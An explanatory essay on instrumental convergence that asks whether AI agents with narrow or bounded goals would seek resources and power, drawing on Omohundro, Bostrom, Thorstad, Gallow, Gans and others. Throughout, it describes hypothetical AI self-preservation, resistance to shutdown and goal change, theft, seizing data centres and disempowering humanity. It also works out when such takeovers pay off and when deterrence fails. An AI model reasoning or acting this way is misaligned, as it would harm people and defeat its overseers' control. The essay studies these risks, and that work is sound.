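# Would an AI with a narrow goal seek resources and power? Instrumental convergence and ambiguous goals

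## What is a narrow goal, and what does instrumental convergence say about it?

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to pursue many of the same means. For example, an agent trying to cure a disease and an agent trying to win at chess both do better if they keep running, and both can use more money and computing power. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have relied on this idea since about 2008 because, if it is right, they can predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its goal.

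Much of this literature illustrates the hypothesis with goals that sound harmless, such as making paperclips or calculating digits of pi. The examples are striking because a trivial aim leads to a catastrophic result. But most of the famous goals, though trivial, are large in scope.

### Goals, means and expected utility

A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. An instrumental reason to do something depends on both the agent's goal and the facts. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin illustrates this with an umbrella in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but that reason disappears if the umbrella is full of holes or the person would rather get wet.

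Economists and AI researchers make this exact with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Suppose a woman gives 10 to a dry walk with her hands free, 8 to a dry walk carrying an umbrella, and 0 to a soaking. The chance of rain is 30%. Taking the umbrella yields 8 for certain. Leaving it at home yields 10 with a probability of 0.7 and 0 with a probability of 0.3, which averages 7 when each outcome is weighted by its probability. This weighted average is the act's expected utility, and an agent that maximizes expected utility takes the umbrella. If the chance of rain falls to 10%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 9, so she leaves it. She no longer has the instrumental goal of taking an umbrella, even though her preferences haven't changed.

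In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) explains why an AI would choose in this way. He describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. The agent will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards, and a rival can take its money by betting against it. A theorem in economics says that an agent that avoids every such trap behaves as if it were maximizing some expected utility. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for these flaws in itself and remove them unless doing so took too many resources. Others are less sure that the pressure to be consistent is strong, since an agent loses little by being somewhat inconsistent if no one exploits it.

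### The drives and the thesis

The idea that some means are useful for almost any goal is older than AI. Sharadin traces it to Kant and John Rawls. On one common reading, Kant argued that beings with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever they are trying to do. Rawls's "primary goods" are things a rational person would want under any conception of a good life. Both drew comforting conclusions, Kant that people have reason to help one another and Rawls that they have reason to agree on fair institutions.

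In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in early 2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share a set of "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would try to model their own workings and improve themselves. They would make their goals explicit as utility functions and try to act as rational economic agents. They would protect their utility functions from modification and the mechanisms that measure their success from corruption. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, later sorted the drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

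His running example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If the roboticist seems likely to keep trying, it has reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It also has reason to rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors, and to break into other machines for the computing power to search more deeply. It would resist an attempt to make it care about checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. The robot needs no malice to have these reasons, because nothing in its utility function counts against theft or murder.

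In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the idea more cautiously and gave it its present name. His instrumental convergence thesis is that several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people don't have a drive to file their tax returns, though filing them serves nearly everyone's purposes.

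Bostrom lists five such means. Self-preservation helps any agent whose goal extends into the future, because an agent that still exists can keep working toward it. Goal-content integrity means keeping one's final goals unchanged, since a future self with different goals would work toward something else. Bostrom considers this more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself and need not care which copy survives. Cognitive enhancement improves the agent's decisions. Technological perfection lets the agent achieve more with the same inputs, and resource acquisition gives it more inputs.

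He also attached conditions to most of them, which popular retellings tend to leave out. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. New technology is worth pursuing only if its benefits justify the effort and resources needed to develop it and learn to use it. An agent that can't easily gather resources, or turn raw matter into something useful, may often gain too little from gathering more to justify the effort. An agent with rivals of similar strength may find that they have already taken the available resources.

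The thesis also does not cover every goal. The *Basic AI drives* page on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion, lists some exceptions, such as an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible or one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. Sharadin is right that such cases do not refute Bostrom, who claimed only that the thesis holds for a wide range of goals. But they do show that we cannot assume the thesis applies to an agent just because it has a goal.

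Two standard examples involve mathematical goals. In Bostrom's, a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human abilities) has no final goal except to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as this helped it calculate more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from a world without humans, it would turn on them, because people are possible threats and their bodies are usable matter. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, had earlier suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, might seize all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers to work on the problem.

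Both examples also depend on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Without this premise, one could object that a machine intelligent enough to take over the planet would also be too wise to care only about digits.

### Four senses of "narrow"

A narrow goal differs from a narrow ability. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could only play chess, and no one feared that it would steal money. Omohundro's robot has a goal as narrow as Deep Blue's task, but it also broadly understands plugs, money and people. The arguments concern agents like this robot, which have general abilities and a narrow goal.

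The aim itself can be restricted in at least four ways. It can be simple enough to describe in a few words. It can have a limit on amount, such as one million paperclips. It can also have a limit in time, so that nothing after Friday matters to the agent, or in place, so that nothing outside one building does. A bounded goal is one that an agent can fully achieve, while an open-ended goal is one that it can always achieve more of. The well-known examples differ greatly in which of these limits they have.

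| Goal | Simple in content? | Limit on amount | Limit in time | Limit in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win as many chess games as possible | Yes | None | None | None |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Yes | None | None | None |
| Calculate decimals of pi indefinitely | Yes | None | None | None |
| Settle the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | One proof or disproof | None | None |
| Count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay | Yes | One count | None | One island |
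| Make ten paperclips in this workshop by noon | Yes | Ten | Noon | One workshop |

Bostrom also invented the sand-counter. The last row is an ordinary errand, much closer than the first three rows to the tasks people give machines.

The best-known example of a narrow goal is the paperclip maximizer. An early published version appears in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into factories. The goal is narrow only in content, and even the content is less simple than it looks, since someone has to decide what counts as a paperclip. Each further paperclip adds to the machine's utility, so more steel, energy or territory is always useful. The pursuit of resources follows almost directly from the words "as many as possible", so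 the example doesn't prove that an agent with a small task would consume the world.

Minsky's case is a better test, because one correct proof would complete the goal. The agent seeks resources there because the proof is difficult and might need more computation than any existing machine can supply. So even when a goal is limited, there may be no fixed limit on the resources an agent would take to achieve it.

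Something similar holds for goals limited in place or time. A goal limited in place restricts where outcomes matter to the agent, but not where it may act. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, such as its home planet. He argues that it would still have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos, both to build computers that work out better uses for the favoured region and to surround that region with ever stronger defences. The argument depends heavily on how little effort this would take. Bostrom assumes self-reproducing space probes, so that a single successful launch opens up much of the universe. He concedes that the returns on further safeguards may fall steeply, but when expansion takes so little effort, a tiny benefit is enough to justify it. Gaining resources takes any present-day agent far more effort,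 so the same benefit might not justify it.

A deadline seems more promising as a restraint, though only because it limits what an agent can do beforehand. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal that reaches into the future. An agent that cares about nothing after noon therefore has no reason to survive past noon, though it may still object to being switched off at eleven. Bostrom also limits his strongest claim about cognitive enhancement to agents that have "fairly unbounded" goals and are in a position to become the first superintelligence. Some of his argument's force therefore depends on the absence of limits, although he also thought that a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips might not stop an agent from gathering resources without end.

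### From useful means to catastrophe

"Instrumental convergence" often refers to several claims at once, so people who accept a weak one may be credited with a strong one. The philosopher David Thorstad's sceptical paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes three of them. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

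Goal Realization is the easiest claim to defend. Energy is useful for most projects, and an agent that cannot use its surplus directly can trade it for something it can use. Goal Pursuit is harder to defend because it is about what agents will do, not just about their goals. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals is not always willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others. Sharadin, who doubts that the pessimistic argument works at all, adds that even if almost every agent had some reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, the reason would probably be very weak, and an agent may never act on a weak reason. Thorstad also mentions, but sets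 aside, a doubt about whether artificial agents will have and optimize goals in the required sense.

The bank-robbery objection does not apply to the chess robot, because Omohundro gave it one goal and no scruples. A narrow goal therefore strengthens the pessimist's case, since an agent that cares about fewer things has fewer reasons not to commit a crime that serves its goal. But it is unclear whether anyone will build such an agent. Giving an AI a narrow instruction does not in itself give it a single narrow final goal, since the system may bring other concerns to the task. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This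 is some evidence that the model can recognize considerations beyond the stated aim, but weak evidence of how it would act, because a model gives up nothing by answering a question about a hypothetical crime, and an agent in the middle of a hard task faces a different choice.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to establish, because Goal Pursuit doesn't specify how much money or power an agent would seek. Like most people who work, Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people would seize great wealth at serious cost to others, and very few seek permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because people doubt they would succeed and partly because most of them find world domination unappealing. An artificial agent may not share that distaste, but someone who predicts a takeover still has to explain why it would keep pursuing money or computing power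 past the point where a person normally stops.

It is easy to explain why a paperclip maximizer would keep seeking power, since no quantity of paperclips is enough for it. An agent that wants ten paperclips by noon might well look for wire, borrow a tool or ask for access to a locked cupboard, all of which count as a mild form of Goal Pursuit. To explain why that agent would disempower humanity, we need a further reason to think that more power would still improve its chances of success, and that the improvement would be worth the effort and risk.

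## When does gathering more resources serve a goal better than simply pursuing it?

Gathering resources before pursuing a goal may improve an agent's chances of success, but it also takes time and may go wrong. An agent that maximizes expected utility gathers resources first only if the improvement outweighs the delay and the risk.

### A condition for the detour

Suppose an agent wants only one thing, and gives success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. If it pursues the goal directly, it succeeds with probability p0, so direct pursuit has an expected utility of p0. If it gathers more resources first, its chance of success rises to p1. But there is a probability r that someone stops it on the way, and then it never achieves the goal. The delay may also make success worth less. A factor d represents this loss: d is 1 if the agent doesn't mind waiting, and 0.5 if success loses half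 its value in the meantime. The detour has an expected utility of d(1 − r)p1, so it pays only if

d(1 − r)p1 > p0.

Suppose an agent has an easy errand, such as bringing a parcel from the next room, and succeeds 99% of the time without help, so p0 is 0.99. A backup robot and control of the building's doors might raise this to 0.9999. Even if the delay does no harm, gathering these resources first is better only if (1 − r) × 0.9999 is greater than 0.99, which requires the risk r to be below about 1%.

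Now suppose the agent's goal is to find a hard mathematical proof. It has a 5% chance of finding it with its own computers and a 60% chance if it takes over a large data centre. If there is a 20% risk that someone stops it, and the proof is worth as much next year as today, taking over the data centre has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, compared with 0.05 for direct pursuit. The takeover would remain the better choice until the risk reached about 92%.

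Limiting a goal to a fixed amount doesn't determine whether gathering more resources is worthwhile. One parcel and one proof are equally limited, but the agent's chance of success with what it already has, p0, differs between them. More resources can't raise that chance above 1, so an agent that doesn't gain by waiting should never accept a risk greater than 1 − p0 to get them. In these illustrative examples, the ceiling is 1% for the parcel and 95% for the proof.

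If a goal is open-ended, more resources can keep multiplying what the agent achieves. Suppose a machine values every paperclip equally and can make a million directly or a trillion by gathering resources first. It should gather resources first as long as the chance of ending up with no paperclips is below 99.9999%.

The calculation also assumes that an agent cannot return to the direct route after a failed detour. If it can, and loses nothing by the failure, the detour has an expected utility of (1 − r)p1 + r × p0, which is greater than p0 whenever the extra resources help at all and the detour has some chance of succeeding. This is why asking for a tool is usually sensible, since a refusal only takes a minute, while stealing one rarely is, since an agent that gets caught may never finish the job.

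An agent also has to decide how much to gather. Once it has the data centre, its chance of finding the proof is 60%. Suppose a second data centre would raise this to 65%, but trying to get it carries a 10% risk that someone stops the agent. Its chance of success would then be 0.9 × 0.65 = 58.5%, which is lower than 60%, so it should not try to get the second data centre. An agent can therefore have good reason to take some resources but stop long before it controls everything. To argue that it has reason to take over, someone has to show either that each further step would raise its chance of success or that a single large step would.

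### Delay and the quart of milk

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It doesn't need to improve its mind, develop advanced technology, hoard resources or reuse your atoms, and doing any of these would be irrational because you would wait longer for your milk. In the terms used above, p0 is already close to 1 and every minute of preparation lowers d.

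The example works because the errand is easy and the store is presumably close. If the nearest milk were 500 miles away, an agent in a hurry would benefit from getting a vehicle first, since the vehicle would save more time than it took to find. The agent would then succeed sooner by taking the detour, so d would be greater than 1. The cancer case that Thorstad put to GPT-4o, which comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also depends on speed, because giving everyone tumours is the fastest way to test the drugs. So although urgency discourages slow detours, it can encourage a ruthless one that is faster than the direct route.

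A fixed deadline leaves less time to gather resources and then use them. In the essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to break into other machines and put them to use. A faster AI could do more in those ten minutes, so the deadline would restrain it less.

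Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what is useful to have from what an agent will pursue, but he stresses what the agent would have to give up and risk to get it. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it, and he might well fail.

Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence would acquire resources at a much lower cost than we do. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so a claim about low costs is a claim about the agent's desires, which anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should hesitate to make without empirical evidence. This answer is convincing for costs like boredom or distaste, which an alien mind might not feel, but less so for the risk of failure, which counts against a plan whatever the agent wants. A more capable agent would presumably make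 fewer mistakes and evade its opponents more often, so r would fall.

But greater ability also raises p0. A superintelligence that goes out for milk will almost certainly come back with it, so extra resources can add almost nothing. For easy goals, greater ability reduces both the risk of a detour and the benefit of taking one, and we can't say in general which falls faster. Some goals remain hard even for a very capable agent, and for these the lower risk makes the detour more attractive.

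### When resources pay for themselves

If gathering resources first carries no risk and the delay does no harm, it serves the goal better whenever it improves the agent's prospects at all. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) analyse this case mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and they wanted to test the suggestion that a powerful AI with no interest in humans would leave us alone.

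The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region and which of its resources to use there. The available actions depend on those resources. An action changes the region's state and may use up or produce resources. Resources can include technology as well as matter and energy, since a machine can make new actions possible. Regions affect one another only through the resources the agent moves between them.

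The agent assigns a utility to each region's final state and chooses a plan that maximizes the total. If a region's utility is the same whatever happens there, the agent is indifferent to that region. It may still act there, but only to obtain something it can use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns whatever resources the agent puts in and produces some new ones. Their example is making solar panels, which takes energy at first but later repays it. They then prove three results:

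1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best overall plans. Then at least one of its best plans includes taking resources from that region.
2. Let u be the most utility the agent can get elsewhere without drawing on the region. If a cheap lunch in the region would supply resources for a plan worth more than u, then every one of the agent's best plans takes resources from there.
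3. Suppose the agent does care about the region, and the difference between its best and worst states is worth Δu to the agent. It will still take resources there if they make possible a plan elsewhere worth more than u + Δu.

The Bit Universe is a toy world that illustrates these results. Each region contains a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns that bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions.

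Suppose the agent cares only about one region, which contains four 0s, and humans live in another region with four bits of their own. Without touching the human region, the agent can burn two of its own bits and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a utility of 2. If it burns all four of the humans' bits instead, it can turn all four of its own bits into 1s, for a utility of 4, so it burns the humans' bits. By the third result, it would still take resources from the human region if it cared about that region a little, as long as the difference between the human region's best and worst states was worth less than 2.

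This agent wants as many 1s as it can get. Under the same rules, an agent that wanted only one particular bit to be a 1 would need a single unit of energy. It could get this by burning a bit in its own region, so the second result would not apply. It might burn a human bit instead, since it doesn't care which one it burns, but it would have no reason to burn a second. In this model, then, an agent with a narrow goal has a reason to gather more resources only if they make a better result possible. Once it can achieve everything it wants with what it has, it has no reason to take more, though it has no reason to refrain either.

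The model also leaves out most of the drawbacks that detours had in the earlier examples. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, so it never risks failure. Only the final state matters to it, so it loses nothing by waiting. Other agents appear only as part of a region whose behaviour it can predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, and that the model can't show when an agent with ordinary limits would start to behave this way. They think the result still indicates what a less perfect agent would do if it could work out how.

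They argue that the real world offers many ways to gain resources while using few. Every square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds roughly a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living matter. They add that richer supplies in space don't protect us, because an agent could take those and ours too. This is a good reply if the agent can always use more energy, but an agent that needs only a fixed amount might get enough in the asteroid belt and stop there.

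Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the first two results plausible but unsurprising. He notes that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. For agents that do care about us, he points out that designers could give the human region a large weight, so that the agent would move resources into it from elsewhere. This would not necessarily help us, because a large weight protects people only if the agent wants their region to be the way they want it. In the Bit Universe, for example, an agent that cares a great deal about the human region fills it with as many 1s as it can, even if the inhabitants would prefer a different pattern.

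### Trade and retaliation

The case for acquiring resources is much stronger than the case for stealing them, because an agent may be able to get them honestly. Suppose the agent with the hard proof could rent computers and raise its chance of success to 50% without risk. Renting would be slightly better than taking over the data centre, which has an expected utility of 0.48. Theft would be the better choice only if its risk were below about 17%, whereas without the option of renting the agent would have accepted a risk of up to 92%. Theft should therefore be compared with the best peaceful plan, which may include gathering resources honestly.

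Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, two earlier writers on machine ethics, argued that cooperation and trade are useful for nearly every goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade, but only while it gained more by trading than by using force. An agent that could rearrange the world without resistance would have little reason to trade, but they think it is reasonable to expect trade while machines are not much stronger than humanity as a whole.

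Some AIs fall between these extremes. They might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that such AIs are less threatening than they seem, because they are less likely to win a conflict and therefore have less reason to start one. An AI's choice depends on how much utility it expects from cooperation compared with aggression, so it is valuable to offer it good peaceful options as well as to guard the data centre.

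The threat of punishment is less reliable. Carlsmith compares an AI's decision with that of an employee who considers stealing $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would have to leave her old life behind, and if she fails she may go to prison, which is worse for her than not having the money. We can include this by giving capture a negative utility. If the proof-seeking agent gave capture a utility of −3, taking over the data centre would have an expected utility of 0.48 − 0.6 = −0.12, so it would not be worth trying.

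But an agent that cares only about the proof gives capture a utility of 0, the same as any other failure. Its owners can make failure more likely, but no threat can make failure worse for it. An agent with a 99% chance of success within the rules risks almost everything it wants by breaking them, while an agent with a 5% chance risks very little. Deterrence is therefore weakest against a single-minded agent that is unlikely to complete its task within the rules.

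Two sides may fail to reach a deal even when both would gain from one. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a bargaining model of war, in which fighting destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so there is normally a division that both would prefer. Suppose an AI and its human rivals want the same 100 units of computing power, a fight would destroy 20 of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each then expects 40 units from fighting, so an equal split is better for both. But if the AI wrongly believes it would win 80% of the time, it expects 64 units while the humans still expect 40. Those add up to more than 100, so no division can satisfy both sides, and they may fight.

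Goldstein thinks such errors are especially likely between AIs and humans, because it is hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work, and because the two sides analyse information differently. He also expects commitment problems, because a side that will be much stronger next year will find it hard to show that it will still keep this year's agreement. Trade gives an AI a reason to cooperate, but only if it can trust its partners and judge its own strength correctly.

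### A paperclip maker that refuses to build a stronger machine

The economist Joshua Gans accepts that power would be useful to a paperclip-making AI, but doubts that the AI could safely acquire it. His paper *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a "jungle economy", a model in which any agent can take everything owned by weaker agents. The AI begins with no strength, but it can use resources to become stronger, and each increase lets it rob a few more people. If every increase brings in more resources than it uses, the AI continues until it is the strongest agent and owns everything. This repeats the comparison from the second data centre example at every level of strength. The AI must also draw the resources for each increase from what it has already taken, so the first increase must require none.

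So far, the model supports the pessimists. Gans then asks how an AI would become stronger. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialized goals, much as a firm hires specialists, and that gaining power as fast as possible requires an AI that specializes in gaining power.

A paperclip AI that builds such a specialist has the same problem with it that humans have with the paperclip AI, because the specialist wants power, not paperclips. The specialist can use all its maker's resources and will become stronger than its maker, so in the jungle it will take everything and paperclip production will end. A paperclip AI that understands this will not switch the specialist on, because a modest number of paperclips is better than none. It will still build AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, since these can't take its resources. Gans concludes that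 such a paperclip AI would obtain resources only by voluntary trade, and that its existence couldn't make people worse off.

Gans raises two objections to his own argument. The first is that the paperclip AI might give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. He replies that the specialist could never be sure its maker would need no more power, so it would keep using resources its maker wanted for paperclips to build up its own strength. The next section discusses essentially the same worry, about checking after success. The second objection is that an AI might improve itself without creating a separate agent, and keep its original goal. Gans says he can't rule this out, and that if it is possible, the danger returns.

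This second objection is serious because an AI could gain resources in many ways without a specialist that has different goals. It could take over a data centre itself or run more copies of itself. If the copies want the same paperclips, their interests don't conflict. Carlsmith notes that each copy might instead want power for itself, in which case some of Gans's problem would remain.

Gans also treats betrayal as certain. Suppose the agent looking for the hard proof could build a powerful helper that had a 90% chance of staying loyal and, if loyal, would raise the agent's chance of success to 60%. The agent would then have a 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% chance of finding the proof, compared with 5% on its own, so it should build the helper despite the control problem. Gans gives a single-minded AI a reason to be careful about creating a stronger successor, but how careful it should be depends on how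 likely the successor is to turn against it and how badly the AI needs help.

### Agents with several goals

The calculations so far mostly concern agents that have only one goal. Thorstad's bank-robbery example suggests that an agent with several goals would behave better. We can represent this by subtracting the harm the detour does to the agent's other goals from the detour's expected utility. In the proof example, the detour has an expected utility of 0.48 and direct pursuit has 0.05. If taking over the data centre would harm people, and the agent gives that harm a utility of −0.5, the detour's expected utility falls to −0.02 and the agent will pursue the proof directly. If it gives the harm a utility of only −0.1, the detour still has an expected utility of 0.38, so the agent will take over the data centre.

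What an AI's goals are matters more than how many it has. If an AI wants paperclips, staples and a tidy warehouse, more steel and more space would help with all three, so the extra goals give it more reason to gather resources first. An agent would decide against gathering them only if doing so would damage something else it cares about enough.

Thorstad describes two ways an agent could care about humanity and still disempower us. In what he calls catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives too little weight to the harm of disempowering us, such as a utility of only −0.1. In rapid swamping, the agent may give that harm a large weight, but disempowering us lets it achieve so much of some other goal that the gain outweighs the harm. Suppose a machine values each paperclip at 1 and counts human disempowerment as a loss of a billion. It would not take over for an extra million paperclips, but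 it would for an extra trillion.

A bounded goal prevents this kind of swamping. If a proof is worth 1 and the agent counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 2, no amount of computing power can make the takeover worthwhile. Thorstad (2024) similarly suggests that capping the agent's utility in the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model would make it less attractive to strip one region to benefit another. But a bounded goal can still underweight people's interests, so an agent that hardly cares about them may harm them for the sake of a single proof.

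The objection therefore depends on which other goals AIs will have. Training can produce goals that no one intended. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to pursue the keys themselves. When it was later placed among plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that systems with much broader training would make such crude mistakes, and he points out that no known example comes close to an error that would lead an AI to disempower humanity. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats disaster as the default. But the examples come mostly from systems with no chance of taking over anything, so we can learn little from them about how a much more powerful agent would weigh its goals.

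Carlsmith adds that an agent's scruples may restrain it less as its power grows. An AI with only one way to seize power may reject it because it involves lying or violence. An AI that could easily succeed in many ways can look for one that its scruples don't forbid. It also has less reason to worry about failure, so even a small benefit may make taking over worthwhile. This argument is strongest for scruples about methods. If an AI objects to the outcome itself because it wants people to remain in control, choosing a different method won't remove the objection.

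## Does putting a limit on the goal remove the incentive?

An agent with an easy, limited goal gains little by gathering resources first, because it is already almost certain to succeed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered making a machine safe by asking it for only a fixed amount of something, but rejected the idea because of what the agent might do once it seemed to have finished.

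### The million paperclips and the cauldron

Suppose a superintelligence that nobody can stop has the goal of making at least one million paperclips. It would keep making them after it reached a million, because a sensible agent would never be completely certain that it had succeeded. It knows how many it has made only through its cameras, counters and memory, and any of these could be wrong. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it has fallen short, another paperclip makes success slightly more likely, and it has no other use for the steel.

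Asking for exactly one million paperclips stops the agent from making extra ones, but the agent can still use ever more resources to check that it has met this bounded goal, a problem called over-verification. It can count the paperclips repeatedly, inspect each one for defects, and build more and more computers to think about obscure ways in which it might have failed. Allowing some tolerance, such as any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000, doesn't help, because the agent still can't be entirely sure that it has hit the target.

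Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes the same argument with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so its utility can't exceed 1 however many buckets it fetches. The broom maximizes expected utility, which it can always increase by making success slightly more probable. If it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to raise that probability, such as fetching more water in case there is a leak. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it also has a reason to resist being switched off.

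Both examples assume that the agent has no other goals. Bostrom makes an exception for agents whose goals penalize far-reaching effects on the world or who have some special kind of motivation. He also assumes that no one can stop the agent. If someone can, extra checking can be risky for it.

### What another nine is worth

Engineers often describe reliability in "nines", so that 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. The condition for a detour applies to each further nine as well, without the factor for delay. If an agent believes it has succeeded with probability s, a step that would raise this to s′ but has a probability e of permanently ruining the result is worth taking only if

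(1 − e)s′ > s.

Seizing a reservoir to raise the broom's confidence in a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% is worthwhile only if the risk e is below about 0.09%. To go from 99.99% to 99.999%, e must be below about 0.009%. The acceptable risk falls tenfold with each added nine, while the danger of seizing a reservoir stays the same. If there is one chance in ten thousand that people will fight back and empty the cauldron, the broom should seize the reservoir to reach 99.99%, but not to go from there to 99.999%.

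The risk of failure restrains an agent with a limited goal only if a failed step can undo its success, which depends on how the goal is worded. Compare an agent that wants a million paperclips to exist with one that wants to have made a million paperclips. People who defeat the first agent can melt its paperclips down. They can't undo the second agent's success, because it will always be true that it made a million paperclips. The second agent therefore risks nothing by taking a further step, and even a tiny increase in its chance of success is enough to justify one.

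Checking also helps only if the agent can still correct an error. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the agent has made too few paperclips. An inspection would reveal the shortage 80% of the time, and the agent could then make the missing paperclips 90% of the time. The inspection raises its chance of success by 0.1% × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 percentage points. If the agent has no more steel and no way to get any, the same inspection does not raise its chance of success, however accurate it is.

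This weakens Bostrom's most extreme case, in which the agent wonders whether it hallucinated making the paperclips. Recounting them with the same faulty senses won't resolve that doubt, though a new, independent instrument might. If everything the agent perceives is an illusion, it can't make real paperclips anyway, so that possibility gives it no reason to build anything. Only errors that it could find and repair give it a reason to continue. There may be a great many of these, but they could run out, and Bostrom claims only that continuing would "quite possibly" always have a higher expected utility than halting.

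### Would a real machine behave like this?

Some critics accept that an agent with a limited goal could keep making success slightly more certain, but they doubt that anyone would build a machine motivated to do so. Recounting the paperclips for the thousandth time would cost a business money without benefiting any customer. A paperclip factory's owners want a profit, so they would want an AI that understands when further effort costs more than it is worth. These critics think the agent would pursue tiny gains in certainty only if its designers pushed it to extremes that they have strong reasons to avoid.

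The usual reply is that this could happen without the designers wanting it. They have good commercial reasons to build AIs that care about future results and can find inventive ways to bring them about, since only such an AI could run a company or a research project. If they can't control exactly what the AI ends up wanting, it might want something that seems absurd to us. One defender of this reply points out that a person who has eaten 40,000 meals still wants another. But that is a poor comparison, because each meal satisfies a new hunger. A better one is a person who checks the front door ten times before leaving home, but most people check it only once or twice.

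We stop checking whether we have achieved a goal partly because we have other things to do. An agent with several goals would also stop checking one if its time and resources were more useful for another, but only while another goal remained unfinished. An agent that wants a designer suit and a Swiss watch might buy both and then spend the rest of its existence checking that neither is fake.

Over-verification is therefore a serious problem for a pure maximizer that has bounded goals and cares about nothing else. The critics are right that the argument doesn't show useful AIs will be like that. But it does show that a designer can't rely on the number in the goal to make the agent stop, and has to give it another reason to stop.

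### Four ways to word the limit

Time limits seem more promising than limits on amount. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a post from a LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should make it less worthwhile for an agent to invest in infrastructure or in its own intelligence. But a goal with a limited amount could have no deadline, or it could require the agent to reach that amount as soon as possible, by a fixed time, or again every year. Arguably, only the last two are fairly safe.

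In Bostrom's case, an agent that has to make a million paperclips, with no deadline, can always use another century to check them.

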